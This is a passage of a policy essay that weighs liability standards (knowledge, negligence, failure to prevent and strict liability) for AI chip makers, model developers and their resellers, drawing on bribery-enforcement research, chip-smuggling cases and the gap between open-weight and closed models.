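Providers were less likely to reply to the corruption customer, so some of them noticed the risk. But those that replied were no stricter, although a red flag is supposed to lead to more questions. About 33% of them demanded certified identification, compared with 34% for the baseline customer, and 19% asked for no identification, compared with 16%.

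Mentioning penalties to international providers made no statistically significant difference to the share that required no ID. Mentioning the IRS to American providers cut that share by about a third, perhaps because American businesses know that the IRS audits people and collects money. But the American providers did not ask for certified identification any more often. More of them ignored the email, which suggests that a credible threat led them to avoid the customer rather than check who the customer was.

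The many unanswered emails make the results harder to interpret. The researchers sent the silent providers a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business, and more than 90% did not answer that either, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. The researchers also never bought a company, and some providers might have asked for a passport before completing a sale.

Supervision may explain some of the differences between countries. On average, a customer had to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to find one that required no identification, compared with about eight in rich countries. Findley and colleagues note that several countries that regulate these providers had near-perfect records. The United States, which did not license them, had one of the worst.

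### A decade of stricter rules

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after governments had tightened the rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of approaches led to an offer with no identification required, up from 8.7%. The share that met the full standard fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, although refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

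The second experiment used a different pool of providers, so the small decline may not be real. But if the new rules had greatly improved behavior, the results should have shown some improvement. One possible reason they didn't is that many governments had created registers of company owners without checking the entries. The British register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven". End-user statements have the same weakness if nobody verifies them.

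Findley and colleagues also compared countries' laws in 2010 with how their providers behaved. Providers complied more in countries with stricter laws, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. The gap between law and practice was widest in the United States. In a related experiment, researchers asked banks to open accounts for shell companies. The banks also paid little attention to how risky the customer looked.

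These experiments measured how firms treat new customers who email them. A server maker selling $50 million of equipment has more reason to investigate a buyer than a firm selling a shell company for a few hundred dollars, but it also has more to lose by refusing the sale.

### What companies did when FCPA enforcement increased

The United States brought 53 successful FCPA prosecutions between 1977 and 2004, and more than 300 over the next 15 years. Christensen, Maffett and Rauter (2020), in *Policeman for the World*, used this increase to study how companies respond when the government starts to enforce a law. They mainly compared foreign companies that US authorities could easily reach, because the companies had American operations or US-listed shares, with other companies from the same countries.

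After 2004, the companies within reach cut their capital spending in high-corruption countries by about 16% more than the others did. The cut was concentrated among companies whose structure made good internal controls difficult. Some may have decided that leaving a market was cheaper than policing their own staff and agents there.

Companies that stayed seem to have become more careful. When companies under US jurisdiction bought businesses in high-corruption countries, the time from announcement to completion grew by 34%, or about 43 days, relative to other buyers. Christensen and colleagues interpret this as longer due diligence, but buyers may also have waited longer for permits because they no longer paid officials to speed them up. Either would be a change in behavior. However, the estimate rests on relatively few deals, since only 13% of the buyers in the sample were under US jurisdiction.

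Companies operating in high-corruption countries were also 7.5 percentage points less likely to report weaknesses in their internal controls. This evidence is less convincing because most companies began reporting such weaknesses only in late 2004, so the researchers could not check whether these companies already differed from others before enforcement increased.

The study shows that enforcement changed decisions, but it did not measure bribes. It also found that enforcement reduced direct investment from OECD countries into high-corruption countries by about 2.9%, and that investors from elsewhere did not make up the difference. *The OECD Anti Bribery Convention Changing the Currents of Trade* estimates that the 1997 convention, which requires members to ban foreign bribery, also reduced members' exports to countries about as corrupt as Croatia by 5.6% relative to exports to countries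 like Italy. Some of the lost business presumably depended on bribes, but some was probably honest.

### Whether bribery fell or moved elsewhere

Asking companies directly about bribery is unreliable because a stricter law makes them less willing to admit it. Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, avoided this problem by using a "list experiment" in annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam. Researchers ask half the companies how many of, say, three ordinary activities they have carried out, and give the other half the same list with bribery added. If the averages are 1.50 and 1.75, about 25% of companies have paid a bribe, but nobody can tell which ones.

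About a quarter of the companies had paid bribes when registering their businesses. In 2010 the OECD began reviewing more closely whether members of the convention enforced it. The share of companies from member countries that paid these bribes then fell by nearly 20 percentage points. The decline came from companies whose home governments actively enforced the law, so signing the convention alone seems to have achieved little. Results for bribes to win government contracts were unclear.

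Bribery by companies from nonmember countries rose over the same period. These companies may have been paying bribes that companies from member countries no longer dared to pay, or corruption in Vietnam may have been growing anyway. If the first explanation is right, the study overstates the convention's benefits, because Jensen and Malesky used the nonmember companies to estimate what would have happened without the convention.

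Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, tested for displacement worldwide. They collected more than 1,000 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. They counted only cases discovered by someone outside the company's home country, so that an increase in enforcement at home would not make a country's companies look more corrupt.

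Where companies from enforcing countries faced little competition from companies from non-enforcing countries, their bribery cases fell by roughly the earlier average. This is a statistical estimate and does not mean that they stopped bribing altogether. Where competition was most intense, cases among companies from non-enforcing countries rose by nearly twice as much as cases among companies from enforcing countries fell.

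This result and the finding that investment did not shift much to countries outside the OECD may both be right, even though they seem to conflict. A company that already operates in a market can pay more bribes there without investing more.

Bribery can also move from a company to its intermediaries. *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence from Vietnam that companies from member countries had shifted toward bribing through intermediaries. Such a company would appear to have reformed until someone examined its agents. This is one reason to make sellers responsible for intermediaries as well as for their own staff.

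Strict checks would probably displace less misuse for chips than for models. Someone who loses access to one model can switch to a competitor's or download an open one. A smuggler who wants Nvidia's most advanced chips cannot get them from another designer, and US export rules still apply to the chips abroad. But a smuggler turned away by one reseller can try another, so strict checks by a few sellers may change only who handles the servers.

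### What investors made of the 2025 pause

President Trump paused FCPA enforcement on February 10, 2025, and the stock market's reaction gives some indication of what investors thought the law had been costing companies. In *Making Bribery Profitable Again?*, Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2025) examined the share prices of 261 companies that had previously faced FCPA investigations or penalties. These companies' returns that day were 0.69 percentage points higher than market trends predicted, which added about $39 billion to their combined value. The 236 similar companies with no FCPA history had no unusual gains.

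If investors had mainly expected savings on compliance, the second group should have gained too, because it did business in about as many countries. Crippa and colleagues conclude that investors expected corrupt business to become less risky and more profitable.

Part of the rise may have come from investors expecting prosecutors to drop existing cases, which concerned past conduct, without expecting any new bribes. Twelve of the companies were under investigation at the time, and their shares had outperformed by about 4.2 percentage points by the end of the week. Whether or not investors expected new bribes, the result suggests that they took the threat of enforcement seriously. It does not show whether companies paid more bribes or cut their compliance staff after the pause. Bribery cases take years to surface, so good evidence on that may not exist before the end of the decade.

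### Programs that exist but don't work

Researchers have less evidence on compliance programs themselves, partly because companies rarely let outsiders study their internal records. One common part of these programs is a hotline for reporting misconduct. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of about 250 companies and found obstacles to reporting at roughly a fifth of them. A company could therefore truthfully tell a prosecutor that it had a hotline even if the hotline did not work well.

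A chip maker can make the same mistake by counting the site visits its staff complete, because that count is a poor measure of whether a visit would expose a smuggler. The company could test its inspectors by occasionally planting a problem at a site, such as ten servers with swapped serial numbers, and recording how many they find. If they miss eight of the ten, they need better methods.

### Dropping whole regions

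Companies can also over-comply by refusing lawful business to avoid any risk of a penalty. The best-known example is in banking. Banks in small countries need accounts at large international banks to make payments abroad, and many large banks have closed such accounts. In a World Bank survey published in 2015, about half of the banking authorities that responded reported a decline in these accounts. Money laundering rules and low profits were both reasons, so the survey does not show how much of the decline the rules caused.

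Dropping whole categories of customers is consistent with the experiments, in which banks barely distinguished between risky and safe customers. A bank that is bad at telling customers apart can drop the whole category to avoid the cost of investigating each one, and it rarely faces a penalty for turning away someone honest.

Chip sellers have similar incentives. Suppose a server maker earns $200,000 on an order from a small Malaysian cloud company, and a proper investigation costs $50,000. If the investigation clears the buyer, the server maker still makes $150,000. But if it expects a 2% chance of a $10 million penalty despite a clean report, the expected penalty is $200,000, so it would lose $50,000 on average by selling. The server maker is more likely to sell if a careful check greatly reduces the penalty it expects.

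### How many chips smugglers divert

Counts of documented shipments give a minimum for the size of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS searched trade data and Chinese government records for explicit mentions of restricted Nvidia chips and traced 50 shipments over three years, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, or about $30,000 each.

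These amounts are tiny compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. A careful smuggler would not name a restricted chip on a customs form. Estimates of smuggling should not include the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed imported, however, because nobody has shown how much of it, if any, went to China.

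In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether a policy is working. If smuggling fell by half, to 70,000 chips, the new figure would still be within it.

The estimate also counts the number of chips. Newer chips are far more powerful, so smugglers could move fewer each year and still supply China with more computing power.

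### What Nvidia changed, and when

Nvidia has tightened its controls considerably in 2026. Most clearly, it cut its list of approved customers in Asia by more than half, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarizes in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*. Nvidia reportedly sent staff to customers' data centers, checked contracts and interviewed end users. Huang described other changes in his Senate testimony on December 3 but did not say when Nvidia had made them.

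| Change | When | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Customer list cut by more than half, with site visits and interviews | Reported after May 2026 | Super Micro indictment in March, raids in Taiwan in May, and demands from Washington |
| Fleet Intelligence, software to help detect and prevent smuggling | In use by December 3, 2026 | Bill on tracking chips, introduced in May 2025 |
| Chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence | Posts created by December 3, 2026 | Possibly the Megaspeed investigation, depending on the date |
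| Board committee on national security and export controls | Set up by December 3, 2026 | Possibly the Megaspeed investigation, depending on the date |
| Chief security officer to report directly to Huang | Announced December 3, 2026 | Megaspeed investigation and congressional hearings |

The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered, at least for the customer list. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia acted after Washington pressed it to tighten its compliance, which is some evidence that enforcement can change a chip maker's conduct even when prosecutors have not charged it. But Nvidia faced several kinds of pressure at once, including criminal cases against other people, the threat of new laws and bad publicity. The timing therefore doesn't show which liability standard, if any, Nvidia was responding to.

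Some of the measures were also not entirely new. A whitelist and a site-visit rule were already in place at the time of the Keelung order. More site visits would not prevent a similar case unless an independent party checked the results.

A shorter list of approved customers is not necessarily safer. Suppose Nvidia had 1,000 approved customers, 20 of them smugglers, and cut the list to 450. If it dropped customers at random, about nine smugglers would remain, still 2% of the list. If it caught 16 of the 20 through inspections, only four would remain, or 0.9%. Even then, 534 honest customers would lose their approval, and the four remaining smugglers could place larger orders.

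Nvidia has the information to tell which of these is closer to the truth. It could hire an independent auditor to reinvestigate a random sample of the customers it dropped and report how many showed signs of smuggling. If almost none did, dropping them was mostly over-compliance.

Huang gave no figures on whether diversion fell. He said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for closer cooperation with the government. The closest evidence of a fall is a Tom's Hardware report that Chinese companies were finding restricted chips harder to get. The report attributes this to the crackdown by the United States and its allies, and Nvidia's measures were only part of that crackdown. Chips were also scarce because Beijing had refused to let Chinese companies buy the H200 chips that Washington now allowed, and because, according to one technology executive, China's own chip suppliers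 had sold out. Strong demand could therefore explain much of the shortage even if smugglers were moving as many chips as before.

### What detected cases cannot show

US prosecutors have announced several large smuggling cases since 2025. The number of cases depends on both how much smuggling there is and how much of it investigators find, so it does not show whether smuggling has grown or enforcement has started to work.

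Suppose smugglers divert 100,000 chips in one year and investigators trace 2,000 of them (2%). The next year, better enforcement cuts diversion to 60,000 chips and raises the number traced to 3,000 (5%). Detected smuggling has risen by 50%, although actual smuggling has fallen by 40%. If investigators had instead lost half their staff, detected smuggling could have fallen while actual smuggling grew.

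Detected cases are also unrepresentative, because investigators are more likely to find operations that are large, careless or reported by someone inside. Insiders were prominent in the Keelung and Super Micro cases, but this does not show that most smuggling needs an insider, because schemes involving insiders leave more evidence, such as emails and colleagues' testimony. These cases also cannot show how often a company's checks succeed, since a smuggler who gives up after a few questions never appears in an indictment.

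The same problem affects the worldwide bribery study, which relied on alleged cases, but it affects the Vietnamese survey much less because its method did not depend on anyone getting caught.

Random checks would measure diversion better. Suppose auditors picked 300 restricted servers at random from all those sold to Southeast Asia and tried to find each one running. If they found 294, 2% of the sample would be missing, and the share missing among all those sold there would probably be between about 1% and 4%. Some missing servers would have innocent explanations, such as repairs. But if auditors repeated the check every year, a fall from 8% missing to 2% would be much stronger evidence of progress than the number of arrests.

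Governments could also copy the shell company experiment. They could send resellers orders that differ only in their red flags, and record which resellers ask for the end user's name, which check the answer and which offer to ship. Repeating the test after a change in the law would show whether resellers had started to ask more questions or had only stopped replying to inquiries from countries such as Malaysia.

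## Which liability standard fits which seller

The bribery evidence suggests that enforcement can change how companies behave, but lawmakers still have to decide which liability standard to enforce. They have four main options for a maker whose reseller supplies a smuggler or a criminal.

| Standard | What keeps the seller safe | Who bears the remaining harm | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
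| Actual knowledge or willful blindness | Stopping once it thinks misuse is very likely | Victims | Collecting little information |
| Negligence | Taking reasonable care | Victims of misuse that reasonable care would not have stopped | Doing what the rest of the industry does |
| Failure to prevent, with a defence | Having procedures it can prove were adequate | Victims, unless the court also orders compensation | Good record-keeping, and sometimes paper programs |
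| Strict liability | Only avoiding the harm altogether | The seller, until its money runs out | Dropping risky customers, or selling through firms with no assets |

A knowledge standard benefits a seller that asks few questions, unless someone can show that it was avoiding the answers. A negligence standard removes most of that advantage, but the victim has to prove that the seller was careless, often from documents that the seller holds. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, the seller has to prove that it was careful.

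### The argument for holding the maker liable

The case for making a chip maker or model developer answer for misuse by its resellers' customers has four premises:

- The maker profits from the sale.
- It can prevent misuse more cheaply than anyone else who would try.
- It can find out what it needs to know.
- A buyer it refuses will not simply get the same thing elsewhere.

The first premise is about fairness, and liability could still be useful even if that premise is false. The other three matter more, because if any of them is false, liability may raise prices and turn away honest customers while preventing little harm.

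### Does the maker profit from misuse?

A chip maker earns as much from a smuggled server as from any other, but when chips are scarce, smuggling adds little to its profit because it could have sold the same chips to an honest buyer. Its salespeople may still ignore signs of smuggling, because their bonuses depend on making the sale.

A developer earns very little from one fraudster, but a broker with thousands of accounts can be a valuable customer. A developer that publishes open weights receives no payment for them, although the release may attract investors and business customers.

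Even when a developer does profit from a customer who misuses its model, that profit alone doesn't justify much liability. If a developer earns $20 from a subscriber who does $10 million of damage to a hospital, fairness might require it to give up the $20. Anyone who wants it to pay the $10 million has to show that liability would prevent such attacks, or that the developer can bear the loss better than the hospital can.

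### Who can prevent misuse most cheaply?

Economists often recommend placing liability on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used this idea to oppose the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws. A brokerage has a compliance team and knows what it is using the model for, while the developer would have to anticipate every possible violation by every user. Cato argues that even an individual can get legal advice about one transaction more cheaply than a developer can guard against violations in all transactions. Cato also expects plaintiffs to sue the developer because the developer has the most money, which would leave it paying for other people's violations.

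This argument is convincing for users who want to obey the law, but less convincing for deliberate crime. A thief can avoid stealing at no cost, but won't, so we should ask who can prevent the theft most cheaply among those who would respond to liability.

Which company is best placed to prevent misuse depends on the task. A model reseller already deals with its customers, so it can check their identities more cheaply than the developer can. But the developer can filter requests from all its resellers with one system and spot patterns that no single reseller would see. For chips, the reseller may itself be the smuggler, so a company further up the supply chain has to do the checking.

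A developer of open weights can do little about misuse after release, but it can take inexpensive precautions beforehand. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Further training may restore that ability, but it would require skill and money.

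The FAIRR Act is also milder than Cato's objection suggests. It would excuse providers that took reasonable preventive steps, so it resembles a failure-to-prevent offence. However, Cato notes that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, interpreted it as imposing strict liability.

### Can the maker find out enough?

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people cannot instinctively predict how an AI system will cause harm, because its behavior differs from human behavior in unexpected ways. Its creators could predict more by testing it, but Rane thinks they currently have the least incentive to do so.

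Ramakrishnan points out that testing has limits. The maker of a model that only drives cars can list most of the ways it might go wrong, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to foresee every misuse, and an insurer will struggle to price the risk.

To supervise a reseller, a developer needs to know roughly what its model can do and who is using it, but it doesn't have to foresee every crime. A developer that hosts its own model can learn a good deal about both, while one that releases open weights can test what the model does but cannot find out who will use it. A chip maker already knows what its chips can do and mainly needs to find out where they are and who runs them, which good inspections can usually establish.

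### Where refused buyers go

The last premise is weakest for models, because a person who loses access to a hosted model can download an open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models using an index designed to track progress over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. These figures cover only public models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated an average lag of four months for January to May 2026.

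The gap is somewhat wider for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A hacker whom a developer turns away therefore loses a few months of progress. The replacement model may also refuse fewer requests. GLM-5.2, one of the two models AISI tested, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a separate evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

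Turning hackers away can reduce damage even if most of them switch to another model. Suppose developers turn away 100 hackers, 80 of them switch to an open model, and each of those does 70% as much damage as before. Total damage falls by 44%. For scam emails, which older models write well, the reduction might be close to zero. It should be larger for attacks that only the newest models can carry out, and delaying those attacks by several months gives defenders time to use the same models to find and fix flaws first.

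The largest open models are also hard to run privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users will need a hosting company, which can check them and cut them off.

Displacement also affects how to judge an open release. If an American developer withholds a model weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, criminals lose little, since they can use Kimi instead. Releasing a model more capable than every other open model adds more risk. AISI calls the risk of misuse from open weights "persistent and irreversible", as The Decoder reports, but also recognizes that users benefit from models they can run privately and that no provider can shut down.

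For chips, the premise supports liability for the maker more than for the reseller, because every reseller of Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia.

### How a rule for one company changes another's effort

A lawmaker might accept this argument but regulate only the companies closest to users. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how that can make a product less safe.

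In the simplest version of the economic model, a developer builds an AI model with some level of safety, and a second company adapts it and can make it safer. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

Suppose the two companies split revenue equally. A company that adds an amount *x* of safety earns an extra 0.5*x* and pays *x*². Each company profits most by adding 0.25, so with no regulation the final safety level is 0.50. The table applies the formulas to three possible rules, keeping the split equal.

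| Rule | Developer adds | Second company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Second company's profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Second company must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Second company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and second company 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

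When only the second company has to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety. The second company has to make up the difference, because its only alternative is to leave the market and earn nothing. The developer saves that money and loses almost no revenue.

With these numbers, the rule backfires if it requires a level between 0.375 and 0.50. If the required level is lower, the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its effort. If it is higher, the rule forces the companies to exceed the level they would have reached without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that when two companies share revenue and have costs of this form, there is always some weak rule for the second company that backfires.

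The last rule makes both companies better off than no rule because it makes the second company's promise to invest more credible. Each would gain if both invested more, but without a rule the second company would do better to break its promise once the developer had invested.

The model assumes that safety brings in revenue, that both companies know each other's costs, that they obey the law, and that one company's effort can replace the other's. These assumptions are fairly realistic for a developer and a medical software company selling to hospitals, which value a safe product. They are less realistic for chip diversion, because checking buyers usually loses sales. If safety earned nothing, neither company in the model would invest in it without a rule, and a weak rule could not make things worse. Laufer cautions that the model does not measure any existing law or show whether liability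 works better than audits or taxes (*Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Fast Company Middle East).

Still, if a law required only resellers to check customers, a developer might respond similarly, relaxing its own monitoring and pointing to the resellers' legal duty. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by giving the developer a duty too.

### Negligence or strict liability?

In 1880 an English judge argued that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it causes, the public is better off without it. Supporters of strict liability for AI make a similar argument. Ramakrishnan's main reply is that a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model causes but would not receive all the benefit.

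The choice between negligence and strict liability can determine whether a developer keeps selling through resellers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes $3.5 million a year from these sales and spends $1 million of it on sensible checks, but misuse still causes $3 million of harm. Under negligence, the developer doesn't pay for the harm because it took reasonable care, so it keeps $2.5 million. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm, loses $0.5 million and closes the resale program.

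If honest users and the public gain $2 million a year beyond what users pay, closing the program destroys $1.5 million of value a year. If they gain nothing extra, the program does more harm than good and should close, as it would under strict liability. The choice of standard therefore depends on whether these extra benefits exceed $0.5 million a year. Ramakrishnan thinks they are usually large for general-purpose models, as they are for the internet.

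Gabriel Weil and Steven Shavell, two legal scholars who favor strict liability, have suggested that governments subsidize beneficial activities separately. Ramakrishnan answers that subsidizing the developer as a whole would not change how its model responds to a particular question. If the developer must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine, it will make the model refuse too many honest questions, however large the subsidy.

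Some scholars would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This is more plausible because it would not apply to ordinary uses. But American courts have generally not applied that kind of strict liability to people who merely sell dangerous things. The line is also hard to draw. The ability to attack power stations may seem abnormally dangerous, but the ability to find flaws in complicated code is useful to both attackers and defenders. Ramakrishnan argues that judges would end up weighing risks against benefits, as they already do in negligence cases.

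The case for strict liability is stronger for chips than for models, because the harm and its cost are easier to define. A law could set the penalty for each diverted server at twice its value, since a court can't easily put a price on the damage to national security. If 2% of servers were diverted and the government found all of them, the penalties would equal 4% of sales, which a profitable chip maker could afford.

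The drawback is that the chip maker might stop selling in a country where 6% of servers were diverted, because the cost would be 12% of sales there. The chip maker would also have a reason not to look for missing servers. A defence for sellers with good procedures addresses both problems.

### One reseller under four standards

Suppose a developer hosts a model and lets a reseller sell access to it. The developer's account manager notices that the reseller is advertising access for half what it pays the developer, and that many requests come from a country where the reseller has declared no customers. She asks the reseller for an explanation, gets no answer and does nothing more. Two months later, one of the reseller's customers uses the model to attack a hospital. Medical equipment fails and a patient dies.

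Under a knowledge standard, the developer is probably not liable. The manager had suspicions but never concluded that the reseller was supplying criminals, and she took no deliberate step to avoid finding out.

In a negligence case, the patient's family would argue that a reasonable developer would have suspended the account until the reseller answered. The developer might reply that the attacker would have done the same thing with an open model. If the court believed that, the family would lose even though the developer had been careless. The case would also be harder if the attacker had only stolen money, because negligence law, as Ramakrishnan notes, protects people from purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances.

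Suppose a new law made it an offence to fail to prevent resellers from supplying criminals. A developer with no procedure for unanswered questions would be guilty. If it had a good procedure that this manager forgot to follow, it might be acquitted, since the offence depends on how the developer handles resellers in general. It would normally still be liable for negligence in handling this account, because employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work.

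Under strict liability, the warning signs make no difference. The family has to show only that the developer's model helped to cause the death.

The table changes one fact at a time and assumes that the family can prove causation.

| What the developer did | Knowledge | Negligence | Failure to prevent | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected hackers and canceled an audit to avoid proof | Probably liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
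| Had no procedure and never followed up | Not liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Had a good procedure, but one employee forgot it | Not liable | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Liable |
| Audited the reseller, but excellent forgeries fooled the auditor | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a seller that has taken steps listed in advance. It gives more certainty than a defence of adequate procedures, which a court assesses only after something has gone wrong. A small reseller may value that certainty most, because it cannot afford a long trial.

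Rane suggests something similar for developers. Courts would presume that AI behaves unpredictably and is unsuitable for decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of how its model behaves, independent tests covering the full range of real uses, and data and code that others can check. It would also need a process for reviewing new uses of the model before they begin. This would reward developers for investigating risks.

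Lists of steps go out of date, however, and a seller has no legal reason to do more than the list requires. A better safe harbour would depend partly on results, such as a reseller's record in test purchases. The test has to include enough fake customers to reliably catch a reseller that accepts some bad ones. A reseller that accepts one bad customer in ten has a 12% chance of rejecting 20 fake customers in a row, but only a 1.5% chance of rejecting 40.

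The protection should expire after a year or so and never cover a seller that knew about the misuse. It should also require more than careful companies already do. Otherwise, companies could conclude that they can safely do less, as they do under the weak rules in Laufer's model.

### Duties that begin with a government notice

Under a narrower rule, the seller would have to act only after the government names a customer, which BIS can already do for chips through its "is informed" letters. The seller wouldn't have to guess which customers are dangerous, and a court could easily establish when the duty began.

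The weakness, as the Megaspeed case suggests, is that sellers may wait for a notice that never comes. A notice should therefore add to the seller's ordinary duty of care, not replace it.

A notice must also be one the seller can comply with. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East. If the government had named particular accounts, Anthropic could have closed those and kept the models available to other users.

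For open weights, the government would do better to notify hosting companies than the developer.

### Liability that rises with control

These arguments favor different standards for different sellers, depending mainly on how much each can still control.

| Seller | What it controls | Standard that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Chip exporter that ships without a required license | The shipment | Strict civil liability |
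| Chip maker selling through resellers | Who gets approved, and who gets more chips | Failure to prevent, with a defence |
| Developer hosting its own model | Every account and request | Negligence, with a duty to act promptly on a credible notice |
| Model reseller, or company hosting an open model | Its own customers | Negligence, with a safe harbour for small firms |
| Developer publishing open weights | Testing, safeguards and the decision to publish | Negligence in that decision, for the risk the release adds |

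A failure-to-prevent offence suits chip makers because diversion seldom has a victim who can sue, and the maker holds the evidence about its checks. The defence protects a maker deceived by a skilled smuggler. Negligence suits hosted models because misuse often has identifiable victims who need compensation, and courts can consider a model's benefits to everyone else.

The main objection to this approach is that companies could reduce their liability by giving up control. A developer could publish a model's weights instead of hosting it, and a chip maker could stop vetting its resellers. Courts would therefore have to treat giving up control as a decision that can be negligent. A developer that published a dangerous model mainly to avoid responsibility for its users would be liable for the harm that a reasonable developer would have foreseen and prevented by hosting the model.
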